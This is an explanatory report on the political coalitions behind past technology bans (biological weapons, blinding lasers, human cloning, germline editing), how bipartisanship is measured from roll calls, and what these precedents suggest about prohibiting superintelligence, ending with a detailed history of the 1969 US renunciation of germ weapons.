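# Bipartisan coalitions behind past bans on technologies, and what they imply for restricting superintelligence

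## What was banned, and how to tell whether a coalition crossed party lines

Since 1969, governments have banned or halted, wholly or in part, biological weapons, blinding laser weapons, human reproductive cloning and heritable gene editing. People who want to restrict superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, cite such cases as evidence that a society can reject a technology within its reach. In the United States, it matters whether Republicans and Democrats backed these bans together. A treaty, for example, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and neither party has held two-thirds of the seats since the mid-1960s.

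### The four technologies

SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* defines biological weapons as bacteria, viruses or toxins together with some means of spreading them to do harm. Armies wanted them because a small quantity released upwind might sicken or kill people over a wide area and leave the buildings standing, at a fraction of the cost of nuclear weapons. The low cost was also a reason to object, because a nuclear power had little to gain from a weapon of mass destruction that poor states could afford. Other critics pointed out that disease spreads past front lines and that many of the victims would be civilians.

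Blinding laser weapons are designed to destroy eyesight permanently. Even a low-power beam can ruin the part of the retina used for fine detail if a person looks straight into it, and stronger beams can cause bleeding inside the eye, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a US group that follows weapons policy. Militaries were attracted to a silent weapon that acts at the speed of light and could incapacitate a gunner or pilot without killing them. Objectors thought blinding was crueller than most wounds because no surgeon can restore a burnt retina. Armies also use lasers to measure range, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, and they did not want to give up those uses.

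Reproductive cloning means making a cloned embryo in order to bring a child to birth. A technician replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from an existing person's body cell and prompts the egg to divide. A doctor then places the embryo in a womb, and the resulting child would have almost exactly the same genes as that person. Scottish researchers produced a sheep, Dolly, this way in 1996, but nobody has demonstrated a human case. Few people wanted reproductive cloning, and they were mostly couples with no other way to have a genetically related child. Cloning had a poor safety record in animals, where most cloned embryos died and many survivors were ill, and many people felt that nobody should order a child as a copy. People disagreed more over research cloning, which starts with the same steps but stops in the laboratory, where scientists study the embryo or take stem cells from it. Many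 patients and scientists wanted research cloning, but people who regard an embryo as a human life objected strongly because taking the cells destroys the embryo.

Germline editing changes the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it practical in the 2010s. Supporters of germline editing hope to stop families from passing on cystic fibrosis, sickle-cell anaemia and Huntington's disease. Critics answer that descendants would also inherit any mistakes, without having consented, and that wealthy parents would use editing for more than preventing disease. Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), a Californian group that campaigns against heritable editing, warned in July 2026 that billionaires were already investing in "designer baby" technologies.

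### The law in late 2026

| Technology | In the United States | Internationally | What the rules leave allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Executive decision, 1969; treaty, ratified 1975; statute, 1990 | Treaty: Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened 1972, in force 1975 | Defensive research; agents held for peaceful purposes |
| Blinding lasers | Treaty, ratified 2009 | Treaty: Protocol IV, adopted 1995, in force 1998 | Developing and stockpiling them; other combat lasers; incidental blinding |
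| Reproductive cloning | No federal statute; executive decisions of 1997 (no federal money) and 1998 (the drug regulator claims authority); some state laws | European treaty, 1998; non-binding UN declaration, 2005; many national laws | In the US, privately funded research cloning, unless a state forbids it |
| Germline editing | Rider, first passed in 2015 and renewed since; now runs to 11 December 2026 | European treaty, 1997; many national laws; no worldwide treaty | In the US, laboratory editing of embryos without federal money |

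No permanent US federal statute bans two of the four, reproductive cloning and germline editing, and the United States has not ratified a treaty against either one. The ban on blinding lasers has a stronger legal basis, because the United States has ratified a treaty against them, and ratified treaties count as federal law under the Constitution.

The BWC is the broadest of these bans. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons, and reaffirms the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had already outlawed their use. It does not restrict biodefence programmes, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The treaty's secretariat, the Biological Weapons Convention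 Implementation Support Unit (2026), counts 189 parties, while SIPRI counts 190.

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), added as Protocol IV to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is much narrower. It forbids states to use, or transfer to anyone, laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. States must also take feasible precautions, such as training, against blinding people with their other lasers. A soldier who loses an eye to a beam aimed at a gunsight may have no claim under the protocol. States can still develop and stockpile the forbidden weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol gives parties no way to verify one another's compliance. The protocol had 111 parties in March 2025 and the parent convention had 128, according to the UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting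 Parties and Signatories CCW*. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler 2026) also gives 128 for the convention in November 2026.

The American position on human cloning rests on executive action. A 1997 presidential directive withheld federal money from the cloning of human beings. Since 1998, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has claimed that nobody may attempt it without the agency's permission, though no court has tested that claim.

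The germline entry needs the most careful dating because the ban is a rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to use its money for a given purpose, and a rider lapses unless Congress renews it. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product on people in the United States must first obtain an exemption from the FDA. Section 734 of *H. R. 5371*, which funded the FDA for fiscal year 2026, bars the agency from acknowledging an application for research in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". The law treats such an application as never received, so the exemption cannot take effect and the trial cannot lawfully start.

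That fiscal year ended on 30 September, but a stopgap law keeps the clause in force until 11 December by funding agencies under the "authority and conditions" of the 2026 acts (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, 2026). Congress had not finished the full-year bills by 30 November, when Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The House has passed a 2027 bill with the same clause. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, treat the clause as a possible step towards tighter limits, although its wording dates from 2015.

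Jacob Sherkow, a law professor at Illinois, told Lab Manager that the federal statutes and riders are about embryos and that none governs the editing of sperm and eggs. The word "created" in the rider seems to cover an embryo made from edited sperm, but perhaps not the laboratory work before that. Internationally, a survey in the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found relevant policies in 96 of 106 countries, but that count includes guidelines as well as laws, and some of the policies are not bans.

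### Two parties or two outlooks

Support is bipartisan when it comes from substantial numbers of people in both main US parties, and cross-ideological when it comes from people with opposed general outlooks, whatever their party. If moderates in both parties pass a bill over the objections of the left and right wings, its support is bipartisan but barely cross-ideological.

Campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate have supported the embryo rider. Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, proposed the language. In December 2015, the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which does research for the anti-abortion movement, welcomed it in *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* as a "modest but meaningful" protection for embryos. When the clause came under threat in 2019, Marcy Darnovsky defended it in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome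 Modification* (2019). She then led the Center for Genetics and Society, which supports abortion rights and fears a market in children's traits. This cross-ideological support among campaigners doesn't show how many Democrats in Congress wanted the clause, or cared about it.

It also leaves open who brought the clause about. A coalition is the people and groups whose combined pressure or votes produced a restriction. The majority that later approves the restriction is usually larger, and many of its members may have done nothing before the vote. The two are easy to tell apart in the case of a treaty, since years can pass between the decision to seek a ban and the Senate's consent. The distinction is less clear for a rider because Congress has to pass it again every year, so someone who only defends it in 2019 still helps to produce that year's version.

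### What a roll call can measure

In a roll-call vote, the clerk records each member's name and choice, so anyone can count the yes and no votes within each party. Party difference is the gap, in percentage points, between the share of Republicans who voted yes and the share of Democrats who did. Both shares exclude absent members.

A hypothetical chamber has 55 Republicans and 45 Democrats, all present. On Bill A, 44 Republicans (80%) and 27 Democrats (60%) vote yes, so the party difference is 20 points. The other two bills show how cruder measures can fail.

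| | Republicans, yes–no | Democrats, yes–no | Total | Party difference | Party unity vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A | 44–11 | 27–18 | 71–29 | 80 − 60 = 20 | No |
| Bill B | 55–0 | 16–29 | 71–29 | 100 − 36 = 64 | Yes |
| Bill C | 28–27 | 22–23 | 50–50 | 51 − 49 = 2 | Yes |

Bills A and B have the same vote total, but only A has majority support in both parties. Similarly, Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 302* lists the 2001 House vote on cloning as 265 to 162, but that total alone doesn't show whether the support was bipartisan.

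The last column shows whether each bill meets a common test for a party unity vote, in which most of one party opposes most of the other. This test correctly flags Bill B, but it also flags Bill C, where the parties voted almost identically and two members tipped their sides in opposite directions. Party difference describes Bill C better, but it is zero both for a bill that 5% of each party supports and for one that everyone supports. It is therefore useful only alongside the two shares it comes from. There is no agreed figure for how many votes make a party's support "substantial".

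Sponsorship gives earlier evidence of cross-party support than the vote does, because members introduce or cosponsor a bill before anyone knows how the vote will go. But cosponsoring requires little of a member, and sponsors can call their bill bipartisan after recruiting just one person from the other party.

NOMINATE scores, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s, are an attempt to measure how far apart a ban's supporters are in outlook, which party labels and sponsor lists don't show. A statistical model uses thousands of roll calls to place legislators on a scale from about −1 on the left to +1 on the right, so that members who vote alike sit close together. In the model, each vote is a choice between two points on the scale, one for yes and one for no, and members are more likely to choose the nearer one. If yes is at 0.4 and no is at −0.2,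 the dividing point is halfway between them, at 0.1, and members to the right of it should mostly vote yes. The scores also have a second, weaker dimension, so Voteview, the website that publishes them, draws the division as a cutting line across a plane.

This works badly for the kind of alliance that matters here. Suppose the most conservative and most left-wing members vote for a ban, for different reasons, while the centre votes against it. No single point on a left-right line can separate both wings from the centre. Unless the two wings sit together on the second dimension, the model has to count one wing's votes as errors. A vote with many errors may therefore reflect a cross-ideological coalition or just a muddled vote, and a reader can tell which only from the names and the speeches. The scores also summarise past votes rather than measure anyone's beliefs about embryos or lasers.

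### Why a unanimous vote may say little

The Senate approved the BWC by 90 to 0 on 16 December 1974, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*. The party difference is zero, and NOMINATE excludes the vote because it has no real minority. The count does not separate senators who worked for the treaty from those who had no objection to it. The president had renounced the weapons five years before, so a senator who voted no would have been defending a programme that the government had already given up. Opponents who expect to lose also have reasons to miss the vote or side with the majority.

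Bundling makes it even harder to tell whether a ban itself had bipartisan support. Protocol IV was one of five treaties that Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, presented to the Senate together. Democratic presidents had sent some of them and Republican presidents had sent others. The stopgap funding bill that now keeps the embryo rider in force passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Those votes were on funding the whole government, and hardly any members were probably thinking about the rider.

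Some votes leave no record of how each member voted. According to the Advisory Board (2019), a House committee put the rider back into its spending bill in June 2019 by voice vote. Because no names were recorded, nobody can compute a party difference for the one occasion on which the rider had been in real danger. In such cases, the evidence has to come from drafts, lobbying letters, officials' memoranda and failed amendments that predate the vote.

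## Three views of what past bans show about superintelligence

Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence cite past bans as proof that people can turn down a tempting technology. Some opponents reply that those bans were easy because they required giving up so little. A third, less familiar view, found mostly in writing about individual bans, is that a few officials and scientists made the decisions and broad political alliances played little part.

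### Humanity has refused profitable technologies before

Max Tegmark is a professor at MIT and head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he asked his interviewer to imagine how much money could be made from a million clones of him with improved DNA. According to Tegmark, scientists and the public found the prospect disgusting and feared losing control over the species, so cloning acquired a stigma and governments eventually banned it. He said "we can do it again" with superintelligence.

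Tegmark's account of cloning is imprecise. He dates the decisive discussion to the 1970s, about two decades before Dolly, and Congress never outlawed cloning. But his argument depends more on stigma than on law. He told the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck that cloning "became so stigmatized it just didn't happen", as Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025) reports, and he dismissed the industry's talk of unstoppable progress as a "psy-op trick".

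Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate about the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, makes it clearer why an alliance of left and right should matter. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. Tegmark had talked to many of the first signers and found that their reasons differed. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both disliked the idea of workers living on handouts, but conservatives thought it looked like socialism, while people like Sanders feared the power it would give a few companies. Religious leaders asked why they should support atheists who were building a new god.

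Tegmark doesn't think such an alliance has to agree on details. He said the statement was deliberately vague and compared it to the campaign against child pornography, in which people wanted a ban before anyone had settled who counts as a child. Wide agreement created the political will, and experts then worked out the wording. On this theory, legislators start to act because the coalition is broad.

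His institute has also drawn on the history of biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Dr. Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award* (2019) presents the work of Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against these weapons, as an inspiration for people who want a similar "red line" in AI, though the red line then concerned lethal autonomous weapons. After the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, its director of multistakeholder engagements, Emilia Javorsky, asked the world to come together on AI as it had for the Biological Weapons Convention.

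Another version of the argument needs no political alliance. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that people overrate the economic pressure behind new technology. She writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and has held back many valuable ones for reasons of caution or ethics. The FDA, for instance, barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills half a million people a year. Human cloning and genetic modification stand out on her list because many countries have barely pursued them, without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks they would make a country more competitive.

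Development can be slow even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace takes this as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. She also thinks restraint doesn't always require a treaty. Almost nobody wears Victorian dress in the street, because it would look odd, and she counts this as a kind of coordination. She has no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI down, but thinks "probably" is a sensible first guess.

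Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* examines WIRED's coverage of human cloning between 1997 and 2002, when the magazine repeatedly presented it as certain to happen. A February 2001 cover promised it within twelve months, and the president of a cloning company told the magazine that somebody must have done it already because it was "too bloody easy". A quarter of a century later, nobody has demonstrated a human clone. This counts against the claim that cloning was inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that people chose not to clone humans. A technology may also fail to appear because it is hard (Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts) or because few people want it.

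### The bans gave up little

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) respond directly to the cloning precedent. They have a stake in persuading readers that automation is coming anyway, because they run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by asking software engineers to join them.

Barnett and colleagues start from the observation that inventions tend to arrive soon after their prerequisites, often in more than one place. In 1886, for example, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. A society can delay an invention if it has a substitute that works about as well for nearly the same price. Countries that restricted nuclear energy still had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop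 their spread. Barnett and colleagues regard weapons like these as the "true test" of whether humanity can control technology. They also point to American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that nobody has yet had much to gain from breaking the taboo. Cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, and a cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other, so a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage. AI could raise productivity in almost every industry, and they expect a country that rejected it to fall behind quickly. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but not that governments can give it up.

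The essay doesn't discuss the other three bans, but its reasoning easily extends to them. Children with edited genes would also take decades to grow up. A nuclear power that renounced germ weapons kept a far stronger deterrent, and armies that gave up blinding lasers kept their other lasers. Grace and Karpf, who reject inevitability, concede part of the point. Grace lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the valuable technologies that people have held back, but adds that maybe they "just aren't useful". Karpf thinks the arguments for cloning whole human beings were "never particularly compelling".

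In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company himself, objects that nobody could prove the Mechanize founders wrong. They can say that any technology a society builds offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology it doesn't build offered too small a one. This is a fair complaint about the general theory, but it works less well against their point about cloning, because anyone could have worked out in 1997 that a clone would need about twenty years to grow up. Drago also argues that people can change the incentives. For example, governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, as it now does.

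A better reply would be a case in which someone gave up a lot. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but didn't pursue it, either because it would harm others or for ethical reasons. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts figures on three of them. Geoengineering here means deliberately altering the climate to limit warming, and challenge trials deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

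| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the case of COVID-19 |

Two of these sums are in the trillions, so societies have sometimes passed up large gains. But most of the benefit would have gone to the public. A country that cooled the planet would share the result with everyone else, and a drug company would collect only a fraction of the value of releasing a vaccine earlier. Barnett and colleagues have in mind the temptation of an advantage that the builder keeps. The estimates also don't cover the four bans. AI Impacts lists the genetic engineering of humans and biological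 weapons as plausible examples that it has not investigated.

Even if people refuse only worthless technologies, one could still expect them to refuse superintelligence. Grace argues that an AI likely to ruin its makers is worthless to them, whatever it can do. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a similar argument about governments in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He writes that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so in principle all states should be able to agree on a prohibition.

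That only works if the people in charge believe in the danger. In the debate Shapira hosted, Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI without regulation at more than 90%. Even belief may not be enough. Tegmark told The World that AI company heads usually tell him privately that superintelligence is coming anyway and is so dangerous that only they can build it safely.

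### Officials and scientists made the decisions

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 but took several more months to decide about toxins, poisons that living things produce and laboratories can copy. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Matthew Meselson, attributes the end of American toxin research to "one man", Meselson. Belfer Center's *Matthew S. Meselson Honored with the 2019 Future of Life Award* (2019) describes him as "a driving force" behind the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons with Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* also credits him with helping to get the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol.

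These tributes probably overstate Meselson's role, since they come from an interviewer introducing him as a guest, a centre at his own university and an organisation that gave him a prize. But the case for the insiders doesn't depend on exactly how much credit he deserves. A president can end a weapons programme or withhold research money without a vote in Congress, and the Senate approved the convention only long after Nixon had acted. The laser protocol's narrow wording also fits this account, since it allows the uses that armies wanted to keep.

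Karpf describes something similar for cloning, although he is arguing against the idea of a lone genius whom no rule can stop. A university team that secretly cloned a human being would have had to lie to its ethics board and falsify its annual reviews. The university could have dismissed everyone involved, and the junior researchers would never have found another job. Private investors were unlikely to fund the work instead, because they avoid basic research with unpredictable results. A presidential decision about federal money could therefore achieve much of what a ban would, and ordinary university rules could achieve the rest. His explanation doesn't involve an alliance between the parties. It fits germline editing less well, because the embryo rider needed an act of Congress.

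If insiders decide these matters, opponents of superintelligence may gain more from persuading one national security adviser than from signing up both Bannon and Sanders. A restriction made by a few people would also be easier for their successors to undo. The Future of Life Institute seems to value both coalitions and insiders. It boasts of "a remarkably broad coalition" in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), yet it gave its award to a man who did some of his most important work as a consultant to federal agencies. The two approaches may be compatible, since officials are often more willing to listen to a scientist when they expect the public to approve.

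### Four questions that divide them

Tegmark's argument depends on whether the coalitions behind the bans crossed party and ideological lines. Contested roll calls and sponsor lists can show cross-party support, while letters and speeches are better evidence of an alliance between opposed outlooks. How long an alliance lasted also matters, because a coalition that split as soon as somebody had to write the rules would be a poor model for superintelligence, however broad it was at the start. Ball predicted that many signers of the 2025 statement have vaguer worries than Tegmark's, and that a regulator who answered to them might block a useful system because it displaced jobs.

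Historical records and comparisons between countries can help show whether the coalitions caused the bans or only approved of them. Pressure that came before the decision would suggest that they caused it, especially if that pressure appears in the decision-makers' own papers. Papers in which officials settle the matter among themselves on grounds of cost or military use would support the insiders' account. Countries with very different politics have also refrained from cloning humans, so an American alliance of left and right can't fully explain why there are no human clones. A broad alliance that wanted a law and never got one would be further evidence against the power of coalitions. Tegmark could still credit stigma, but he would need examples of scientists or investors who turned down legal work because of what other people would think.

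It is hard to judge after a ban whether anyone gave up something valuable. An unbuilt technology has no sales figures, and inferring that it was useless because nobody built it is circular, as Drago complained. Evidence from before the ban is better, such as military budgets and requirements, patents, and the sums that investors had already put in. Cheating is also evidence that a banned technology was seen as valuable. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and went on developing the weapons, as AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out, so at least one government thought them worth having. This counts against both the view that the ban gave up nothing of value and the view that it worked.

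A banned technology can also become more useful. A Hoover Institution report on biosecurity warns that differences in DNA might let an attacker target one group and spare others, which would undermine one of Nixon's three reasons for abandoning germ weapons. If these weapons became more useful and states still kept to the ban, there would be a much stronger case than there is now that humanity can refuse a tempting technology.

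The last question is whether superintelligence shares the conditions that made the earlier bans possible. Tegmark disagrees with Barnett and the other Mechanize founders about one of them, the availability of a substitute. Tegmark thinks AI tools under human control could cure cancer and prevent road deaths, so people would lose little by waiting for superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues expect such tools to lose out to machines that need no human help. In their example, a worker with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. If companies that keep people in charge continue to earn about as much as those that don't, human-controlled tools are a real substitute. If they fall steadily behind, superintelligence looks more like nuclear weapons, which have no close substitute, than like nuclear energy.

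A ban also needs something definite to forbid. The technology need not exist yet. Many countries have banned human cloning, which nobody has ever demonstrated, despite the claim in the subtitle of Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Ball's objection is harder to answer. Cloning has a recognisable step at which the law can intervene, the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb. Ball doubts that a statute could define superintelligence without also forbidding harmless systems, such as one that solves every outstanding problem in mathematics. He adds that researchers would have to build much of a superintelligence to learn whether it was safe, so a ban might give one licensed group a monopoly. Tegmark would leave the definition out of the law and make companies show, as drug makers do with clinical trials, that their systems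 won't cause specified harms such as overthrowing the government. If a regulator could write and apply such a test, it would largely answer Ball.

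## How the United States gave up biological weapons

Archives have released many of the memos that Nixon's officials wrote about biological weapons in 1969, so historians can follow the decision almost month by month. The memos support part of Tegmark's argument and part of the case for insiders. Members of Congress, most of them Democrats, pushed the administration into reviewing its policy. Officials then chose to give up germ weapons, although the critics had complained far more about nerve gas, tear gas and weedkillers.

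### Dead sheep and nerve gas

The programme faced little opposition for most of the 1960s. *The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971) cites a February 1967 magazine poll in which 89% of 1,800 scientists and engineers approved of continued research on chemical and biological weapons. Ramsden, an Army major, worked from newspapers, hearings and other open sources, so his account is more reliable on the public pressure than on the secret deliberations. In the same month as the poll, 5,000 scientists, including 22 Nobel laureates, petitioned President Johnson for tighter restraints and a White House study of the policy. The next major review did not take place until Nixon was president.

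On 13 March 1968, an Air Force jet was testing a spray of nerve agent over the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and released some of it too high. The wind carried it into valleys up to 45 miles away, where it killed more than 6,000 sheep. Utah's two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, demanded an investigation. The Army first denied responsibility, and defence officials didn't formally concede that nerve gas had killed the sheep until May 1969. Germs had also done harm, but inside laboratories. An Army study counted 578 accidental infections between 1943 and 1968 at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of germ research.

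Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from Buffalo, New York, became interested in chemical and biological weapons after watching an NBC television report in February 1969. He and 23 colleagues obtained an Army briefing, but it left many of his questions unanswered, so he began his own inquiry. That spring the Army was planning to send 27,000 tons of obsolete chemical weapons by rail from Colorado to the east coast and dump them in the sea. Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine, told the Senate that the Army had been ready to take them through large cities without major precautions. He thought the sheep deaths and the dumping plan might have been "blessings in disguise" because they had alerted the country (Muskie 1969). In July, the public learned that 24 American servicemen on Okinawa had needed treatment for exposure to nerve gas, and that the Pentagon was keeping such weapons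 overseas.

Congress responded through the defence budget. Press' *CHEMICAL WARFARE U.S. Bid To Cut Programme* (1969), a newspaper report from that July, described a committee's cut to the programme as the first concrete step to curb it. The committee was conservative and had usually defended military programmes, and the report gave much of the credit to Thomas McIntyre, a New Hampshire Democrat. On 11 August, the Senate adopted McIntyre's controls on chemical and biological agents by 91 to 0, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 62* (1969). Laird, the defence secretary, had endorsed them the day before, so the vote doesn't show how many senators would have defied him. The limits on transport and open-air testing became law on 19 November, as the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records. They restrained the programme without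 ending it, and took effect as law six days before Nixon's announcement.

Some Republicans wanted a change of policy as well. On 3 November, Representatives John Dellenback of Oregon and Howard Robison of New York presented a study of the weapons to the House. Robison also put a speech by Meselson, the Harvard biologist, into the Congressional Record (1969) and said he wholly agreed with its premise that American policy should above all prevent the spread and use of such weapons.

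### What the officials weighed

On 30 April 1969, Melvin Laird, the defence secretary and a former Republican congressman, sent a memo to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie, 2007), a working draft, reproduces the memo. Laird was uneasy about the programmes and the policy behind them. He expected the administration to face growing criticism from congressional inquiries, and named those of McCarthy and of William Fulbright, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He asked for an early discussion in the National Security Council (NSC), where the president and his senior officials consider defence and foreign policy.

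This memo is good evidence that pressure helped cause the review, because Laird was explaining himself privately to a colleague. In public, spokesmen called the review routine, but the administration disclosed it in a letter to McCarthy, who passed the news to the press.

Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May and wanted it by 5 September, but the Pentagon was late. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of declassified papers from the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows that the deadline slipped to October and that Laird asked to be consulted personally on the main questions. He had also told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare) because it lumped together two separate programmes.

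Treating biological and chemical weapons separately probably made the ban easier. Otherwise, officials would have had to settle the future of nerve gas before giving up germs, and the armed forces wanted nerve gas to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), Nixon's classified order, begins by abolishing the combined term for chemical and biological warfare.

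Advisers inside and outside the government were reaching similar conclusions about biological weapons. Twenty-nine scientists, lawyers and arms-control specialists, including Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff, met in Massachusetts on 25 July. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, told Kissinger that the group thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, although it could see a case for keeping a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe. One participant, the former UN ambassador James Russell Wiggins, proposed that the United States give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Nixon's science advisers also found that the weapons had little military value.

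The biology explains much of this scepticism. Anthrax takes one to five days to make people ill and brucellosis one to three weeks, according to a UN table reprinted in Dellenback's study. Strong sunlight, extreme temperatures or a change in the wind can weaken an attack. A general therefore could not use germs to stop an advancing army, or predict how many people they would infect. According to Ramsden, the NSC concluded that biological weapons were essentially for striking first and did not suit retaliation. This undercut the usual argument for keeping them, that they would deter other countries from using theirs.

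The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, still wanted an offensive programme. Laird later acknowledged having to overcome their opposition, and explained that a purely military view leaves out political considerations. The NSC met on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision a week later. No officer is known to have objected publicly afterwards.

Nixon renounced every form of biological warfare, including the use of agents that only incapacitate. He confined research to defence, though his order allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation and promised only not to use them first. The promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

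Nixon justified the ban by saying that germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". But the weapons were not obviously useless. *Biological warfare*, Issues in Science and Technology's review of a history by Ed Regis, notes that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of effort had finally produced results. In the speech that Robison circulated, Meselson said, citing an official American field manual, that a single fighter plane could spray enough agent to kill half the people in an area of 300 square miles.

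Meselson thought that power was a reason for the United States to get rid of the weapons, because their spread would give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it. On this reasoning, Nixon gave up weapons that might have been valuable to many governments but were worth little to his own. Chemical and biological weapons together cost only about $350 million a year, less than 0.5% of the defence budget, and most of that went on chemical weapons, so few contractors can have had much to lose.

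### Meselson and the toxins

The day after the announcement, the *New York Times* reported that many people in Washington and the universities gave Meselson the most credit. It called him a close friend and neighbour of Kissinger, and Ramsden repeated the claim that they were friends. Meselson wrote to Kissinger that he would be very glad if this were true, but he didn't even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge.

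Even so, Meselson had unusual access. He and Kissinger spoke by telephone on the evening of 25 November, and the notes of the call survive with Slater's letter in Meselson's archive. Kissinger told Meselson that his paper had been useful, partly because it showed people inside and outside the government working together. He added, "We did it quietly which made it hard to mobilize objection." He also complained that whenever the White House took a step that was difficult within the bureaucracy, liberals blamed it for not going further.

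Kissinger's remark about working quietly is some evidence against the view that a loud public alliance is the best way to get a ban. At their meeting in July, the scientists had suggested a special commission to educate the public before Nixon announced anything. A long public debate might have strengthened the case for a ban, but it would also have given the Joint Chiefs more time to find allies.

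Nixon had not mentioned toxins. The UN Secretary-General and the World Health Organization regarded them as chemicals, although most producers at that time needed living organisms to make them. The press soon reported that government agencies disagreed about whether the ban applied. On 20 January 1970, Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing that the United States would lose nothing important by treating toxins as biological weapons. Nixon renounced toxins on 14 February. He explained that outsiders would struggle to tell a plant making toxins in quantity from one making germs.

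The dates fit Statecraft's claim that one man ended American toxin research, but they don't prove it. Officials had just promised to close the biological weapons factories, so they could probably have seen the same difficulty themselves.

### Who pushed, who resisted and who got what

| Group | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, Fulbright and their allies in Congress | Safer testing and transport, less secrecy, and a ban on gas warfare that included tear gas | Limits on testing and transport in 1969; a partial renunciation of tear gas in 1975 |
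| Meselson and other academic scientists | No germ weapons, and no gas or herbicides in war | The end of germ weapons in 1969 and toxins in 1970; little on gas and herbicides until 1975 |
| Laird | Relief from hostile inquiries; separate policies for chemicals and germs | Separate policies, and praise from many former critics |
| Joint Chiefs | An offensive biological programme, a chemical deterrent, and freedom to use tear gas and herbicides | The chemical deterrent, and tear gas and herbicides until 1975 |

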